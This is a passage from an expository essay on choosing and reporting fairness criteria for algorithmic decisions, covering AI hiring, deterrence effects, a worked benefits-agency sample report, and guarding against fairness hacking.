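Anthis and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that this problem goes beyond the choice of benchmark. Group criteria require a defined population, a sensitive attribute and an outcome, but people use a general-purpose model for many tasks that involve different groups. A developer cannot equalise error rates between groups in every task, and a model that treats groups equally in one task may not do so in another. This argument applies to the model as a whole. The usual criteria still apply when an employer uses the model to accept or reject applicants for a particular job, and Anthis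 and colleagues recommend evaluations for specific contexts.

Hiring also offers some of the clearest evidence that people respond to being assessed by AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. They did so because they believed AI favors analytical traits, so they were responding to their own idea of the rule, which might be wrong.

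Applicants can also gain by letting a language model write their CV. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to choose CVs they wrote over others. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. If one group has less access to that model, its qualified members will be rejected more often, as in Hu and colleagues' account of coaching for university admissions tests.

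An audit under New York's law might not detect either effect. An audit based on real applications would include any changes applicants had made, but the impact ratio could not separate those changes from differences in qualifications. An audit based on test data could miss the changes if the test CVs came from people who did not expect a machine to read them. The law may contribute to the first effect, because it requires employers to tell candidates about the tool.

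## Choosing which criteria to report

Several published guides help developers choose a fairness criterion. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) offers a decision tree, the Fairness Compass. Its questions include whether a policy requires equal representation, whether base rates differ, whether reliable outcome labels exist, and whether precision (PPV) or recall (TPR) matters more for fairness. None of its questions covers whether people change their behavior in response to the decision rule.

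That omission matters most for punishments. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest emphasising precision when being flagged harms the person, which favours predictive parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also recommends predictive parity under certain conditions, including that outcomes are reliable and precision matters more than recall. But if the threat of being flagged deters people, requiring predictive parity can increase crime, as it did in the court example.

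A decision tree can also lead well-meaning users to a criterion that harms the people they want to help. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, applies the Compass to a bank that wants to improve access to credit. The bank arrives at selection-rate parity, which Liu and colleagues showed can lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores. If the bank answers the questions differently, the tree recommends another criterion. *FairCompass* (2023), which builds the tree into an auditing tool, reports that a reasonable user could arrive at selection-rate parity for COMPAS too.

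An evaluator can avoid some of these mistakes by first settling whether people can respond to the rule, whether evidence and scrutiny are equal, which harms count, and whether the stakes can vary. The answers suggest these choices:

| Situation | Lead with | Report alongside | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot change the outcome, or do not know the rule | Total harm from mistakes, and whether everyone faces the same risk threshold | Calibration and error rates | Δ, if read as an incentive |
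| The decision changes the outcome directly, as with help at school | Outcomes in each group before and after deployment | Counterfactual error rates | Error rates based on outcomes after the help |
| People respond, and evidence and scrutiny are equal | Error rates, including their level | Base rates and Δ | Equal PPV or a common risk threshold |
| People respond, but scrutiny is unequal | An innocent person's chance of being flagged in the whole group | Inspection rates | Error rates among inspected people alone |
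| People respond, but the evidence is better for one group | Total harm, and the harm that enforcing each criterion would add | Error rates, and signals among people whose conduct is known | A gap in any one criterion |
| The stakes differ between groups | An innocent person's expected loss | Stakes and error rates separately | Error rates alone |

### Whether people can respond

People can respond to a decision rule only if they choose the outcome it predicts and know something about the rule. If they cannot respond, as with a diagnosis, the evaluator should report the total harm from mistakes first. The report should still include error rates, because a gap between groups may indicate poor data. If being flagged is a punishment, a gap also gives innocent people a reason to object.

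People who could respond but do not know the rule belong in the same branch for now. If the authority later publishes the rule, the evaluator should repeat the assessment.

The evaluator may not know whether people respond to the decision rule. If an authority wrongly assumes that they do, it may lower its standard of evidence and flag many more innocent people without preventing any offences. If it wrongly assumes that they do not, it may miss a chance to reduce crime. Because the first mistake harms identifiable innocent people for no benefit, it seems reasonable to expect an authority that appeals to deterrence to produce evidence that its rule deters people.

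When the decision changes outcomes, the evaluator should compare those outcomes before and after deployment. Zezulka and Genin ask only for a good-faith effort to anticipate changes in the relevant measures of inequality, such as the gender gap in long-term unemployment. They do not claim that one measure is correct for every policy.

### Whether evidence and scrutiny are equal

If people respond to the decision rule and both groups face equal evidence and scrutiny, an evaluation should report error-rate balance first, because it is then compatible with the most effective deterrence. If the authority inspects one group more, the evaluator should multiply the false positive rate among inspected people by the share inspected, for each group. Otherwise the report would miss disparities like the one in the earlier policing example.

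If the evidence is better for one group, the rule that minimises harm may satisfy none of the criteria. The evaluator should then report how much harm enforcing each one would add. In the earlier example where offending moved the signal twice as far in group 2, enforcing equal FPRs added 0.7 crimes per 100 people, equal crime rates added 2.7 and equal disincentives added 9.5.

Partial versions of these criteria are also worth reporting. In the same example, closing half the gap in false positive rates would add fewer than 0.2 crimes per 100 people, about a quarter of the increase from closing the whole gap. Small departures from the rule that minimizes crime add little crime because the crime rate barely changes near its minimum.

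Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, give a general method for plotting this trade-off when behaviour is fixed. They find the Pareto frontier, the set of rules that cannot be made fairer without serving the decision-maker's goal less well. This requires only the distribution of risk in each group and the values attached to the outcomes. The frontier can show whether an authority could have achieved its goal with less inequality, which matters in discrimination cases. If people respond to the rule, however, the distribution of risk changes along the frontier, so an evaluator would also need a model of that response.

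### Which harms count

Being flagged as high-risk can help or harm a person, depending on the policy. Zezulka and Genin describe two ways for an employment service to use predictions of long-term unemployment. "Doves" give training to the people at highest risk, while "hawks" withhold it from them because they consider them hopeless cases. Someone whose score is mistakenly high would therefore gain a training place under the dove policy but lose one under the hawk policy. A false positive rate means little until the authority explains what happens to the people it flags.

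The authority also has to weigh different harms, and affected people may disagree with its weights. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants devised 47 fairness criteria, and 13 of them set priorities among their own criteria. Eighteen of the criteria were new measures of procedure, which can't be calculated from outcomes alone. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that only six of 26 participants chose the same metric, or combination of metrics, for every personal feature they considered. Both studies are small, but they suggest that reporting a lead criterion alongside others is closer to how people judge fairness than reporting a single number.

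Buijsman proposes a firmer answer, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, in which the evaluator focuses on the most vulnerable group and the criterion that affects it most. This guards against an overall result that looks good only because better-off people gain. The evaluator must still judge who is worst off, which is hard when a group contains both the people a rule wrongly flags and the victims it protects.

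Since no choice of weights will satisfy everyone, the evaluator should report total harm for several weights, as well as the weight at which the preferred rule changes.

### Whether the stakes can vary

An authority that can vary the stakes by group may be able to satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity, but the same decision would then have different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty argue that designers have to choose explicitly whether identical decisions should carry identical consequences.

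An evaluation can report an innocent person's expected loss, which is the false positive rate multiplied by the cost of a flag. If the false positive rate is 20% in two groups, and a flag costs €167 in one and €333 in the other, the expected loss is about €33 in the first group and €67 in the second.

Offending can also fall because the stakes changed. If an authority doubles its fines in the month it introduces a new classifier, the base rate may fall even if the classifier deters nobody. The evaluator therefore needs to know the stakes before and after deployment.

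### A minimum disclosure

Whatever criterion leads, an authority should publish the following for each group:

- the number of offenders and innocent people who were flagged and not flagged, with the uncertainty in each estimate
- the base rate before and after deployment, measured in the same way
- the disincentive, Δ
- the share of the group that the authority inspected
- the stakes
- the contribution to total harm, with the weights stated.

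An evaluation has to report base rates from both training and use, because a model that is fair in training can become unfair in use, as in the earlier school example.

A gap's uncertainty matters because the gap may be due to chance in the sample. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that combines the size of a gap with the probability that it exceeds a meaningful threshold, the width of its confidence interval and the number of relevant cases. It uses these to recommend correcting the system, collecting more data, monitoring it or doing nothing. In the paper's simulations, this reduced average decision loss by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. But even a precisely measured gap may be the wrong one to close, because a gap in PPV may follow from equal error rates when base rates differ.

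### A sample report

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 10,000 people in each of groups 1 and 2 from the court example. It takes €300 from anyone it flags for undeclared work, whether or not they are guilty. Last year, it flagged everyone with an estimated risk above 50%. This year, it announced the same signal threshold, 0.5, for both groups.

In both years, the agency later established the truth about everyone it had flagged and a random 1,000 of the others in each group. These reviews carried no further penalty. Before the change, it named error-rate balance as its lead criterion because claimants choose whether to declare their work, they knew the rule, and tests had found equal evidence and scrutiny. Its report for this year might contain this table, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

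| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 1,534 | 2,470 |
| Innocent people flagged | 2,401 | 1,983 |
| Offenders not flagged | 685 (576–794) | 1,102 (978–1,226) |
| Innocent people not flagged | 5,380 (5,271–5,489) | 4,445 (4,321–4,569) |
| Base rate last year | 29.5% (27.4–31.5%) | 38.5% (36.7–40.3%) |
| Base rate this year | 22.2% (21.1–23.3%) | 35.7% (34.5–37.0%) |
| Δ, in points | 38 (35–42) | 38 (35–41) |
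| Share whose records the agency checked | 100% | 100% |
| Benefit lost after a flag | €300 | €300 |

A reader who prefers another criterion can calculate it from the first four rows. Below, TP are offenders who are flagged, FP are innocent people who are flagged, FN are offenders who are not flagged, and TN are innocent people who are not flagged.

| Measure | Calculation | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
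| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 39% | 45% |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | 31% | 31% |
| FNR | FN / (FN + TP) | 31% | 31% |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 39% | 55% |
| NPV | TN / (TN + FN) | 89% | 80% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | FP / everyone | 24% | 20% |

To check calibration, the reader would need the same four counts for each band of risk scores. Narrow bands would also show roughly whether both groups face the same risk threshold.

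The new rule is an improvement by the lead criterion. Last year, the false positive rate was 8.5% in group 1 and 17% in group 2, and now it is 31% in both. But innocent people in both groups are now more likely to be flagged, which a report that gave only the gap between the groups would not show.

Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how people responded. This table covers both groups together. The middle column applies the new rule's error rates to last year's base rates, as an evaluator would if they assumed behaviour was fixed.

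| | Old rule | New rule, if nobody had responded | New rule, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | 6,797 | 6,797 | 5,791 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,623 | 4,074 | 4,384 |
| Offenders missed | 3,777 | 2,097 | 1,787 |
| Total harm if a wrongful flag is 0.2 times as bad as an offence | 7,122 | 7,612 | 6,668 |
| Total harm if a wrongful flag is as bad as an offence | 8,420 | 10,871 | 10,175 |

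If nobody had responded to the new rule, it would have prevented no offences. It would have flagged 2,451 more innocent people and caught 1,680 more offenders, so it could be better only if missing an offender is at least 1.5 times as bad as flagging an innocent person.

With the measured response, the new rule prevents 1,006 offences and does less total harm if a wrongful flag is less than 0.36 times as bad as an offence. The fall in offences has a 95% interval of about 690 to 1,320, which puts the break-even weight between 0.25 and 0.48. These figures assume that nothing else changed between the two years, so a staged rollout would provide stronger evidence.

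The new rule does poorly in the last row because its threshold is low, and a stricter threshold could also give equal error rates. A common signal threshold of 1.2 would reduce total harm to 8,379, slightly below the old rule's 8,420.

### Reports based on one measure

Some people would prefer a shorter report with a single measure. The two rules show how much the verdict would depend on which measure was chosen. In cells with two figures, the first is for group 1.

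| Measure | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the least risky person flagged | 50% / 50% | 22% / 36% |
| FPR | 8.5% / 17% | 31% / 31% |
| FNR | 65% / 49% | 31% / 31% |
| PPV | 64% / 66% | 39% / 55% |
| Ratio of the shares not flagged | 0.84 | 0.91 |

An evaluation could report only whether a rule applies the same risk threshold to every group. A common threshold is the best rule when conduct is fixed, and checking for one is a good safeguard against an authority that secretly treats one group more strictly. By this criterion, the old rule would pass and the new one would fail, whatever the effect on offending. That is reasonable for a medical test, but too narrow when the authority is trying to deter people.

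An evaluation can report only error rates. These show innocent people how well the rule protects them, and an evaluator can compare them without assigning a value to each harm. But a rule that flags everyone would pass a test for equal error rates, because its error rates are the same in every group.

An evaluation could report only the legally required ratio of selection rates. An evaluator can calculate this ratio without knowing who offended, which helps when outcome labels reflect biased policing or an official's opinion. Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that depend on labels when nobody can produce trustworthy ones. The ratio is also easy to check. However, both rules here pass the four-fifths test, although one flags 2.7 times as many innocent people as the other. None of the participants in *I think this is fair* chose selection-rate parity.

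**Consequences without parity measures.** Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, argue that designers should ask people which outcomes they prefer and then find the policy that best achieves them. Their example is free rides to court for public defender clients in Santa Clara County, California, who can be jailed for missing court. A policy that maximised attendance per dollar would favour clients who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away, so with a budget of about $80,000, this policy would spend an average of $5.38 on each Vietnamese client and $7.40 on each white client.

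Chohlas-Wood and colleagues include a penalty for unequal spending in their objective, so policymakers decide how many court appearances they would give up to make spending more equal. In a survey of 136 Americans, most respondents would accept fewer court appearances to give Black clients more rides, but they disagreed widely about how many. A strict parity rule could therefore impose a tradeoff that few people want.

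This is the strongest of the alternatives because it compares what a policy does to people, but it works less well as a complete report. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume a well-specified statement of preferences, and acknowledge that obtaining one is difficult. Total harm also doesn't show who bears it. In the sample report, for example, wrongful flags roughly quadruple in group 1 and double in group 2. If the authority also publishes the counts, readers can see how the harm is distributed and apply their own weights.

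### Preventing cherry-picking

Publishing many measures lets evaluators emphasise whichever looks best. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. They trained a model on US medical survey data and compared black and white people on 12 metrics. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against black people.

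Choosing which groups to compare creates a similar problem. In the same data, the gap in true positive rates by race was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 23.8. After Meding and Hagendorff adjusted for comparisons on all 134 available attributes, the interval included zero. The adjustment protects against chance findings, but a developer could abuse it to dismiss a real gap by adding irrelevant comparisons to widen the interval.

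A model's fairness score can vary even if the metric stays the same. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) studied predictions of public health insurance coverage. They found very different scores for the same model depending on how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups and which part of the population they tested. Suppose, for example, that two minority groups have FPRs of 10% and 30% and equal numbers of actual negatives. Merging them gives an FPR of 20%, so if the majority's FPR is also 20%, the measured gap disappears. The choice between a difference and a ratio can also matter (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026).

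An authority should therefore record its main choices before it sees the results:

- the lead criterion and the reason for choosing it
- the groups and the population it will compare
- whether it will use a difference or a ratio, and how large a gap would require action
- the weights it will use for total harm.

The authority should also record what would make it lead with a different criterion. For example, it might commit to leading with total harm if tests show that the evidence is much better for one group. The authority could run a private pilot before making these choices, so it should file the record with a regulator before any testing starts.

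Meding and Hagendorff are unsure whether developers should publish every metric. Contradictory results can confuse readers, but they can also reveal moral assumptions. If the authority publishes the counts, readers can calculate the other metrics themselves. If it also chooses its main criterion in advance, it can't pick one later to get the verdict it wants. It should label any later findings as exploratory.

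Choosing a criterion in advance doesn't stop an authority from designing a bad rule that satisfies it. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) shows that optimising some fairness measures can favour particular individuals, so a system may look fair while treating some people unfairly. Wilms and Heitz also find that, for some measures, the best trade-off means preferring less promising people to more promising members of the same group.

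This could happen in the earlier example with four grades of evidence, where flagging grades 3 and 4 gave a PPV of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. An authority could achieve predictive parity by flagging grades 2 and 3 in group A and sparing grade 4, the people with the strongest evidence against them. It would flag 225 offenders and 225 innocent people in that group, for a PPV of 50%. But it would then flag offenders and innocent people in group A at the same rate, so the required disclosure would show a Δ of zero.
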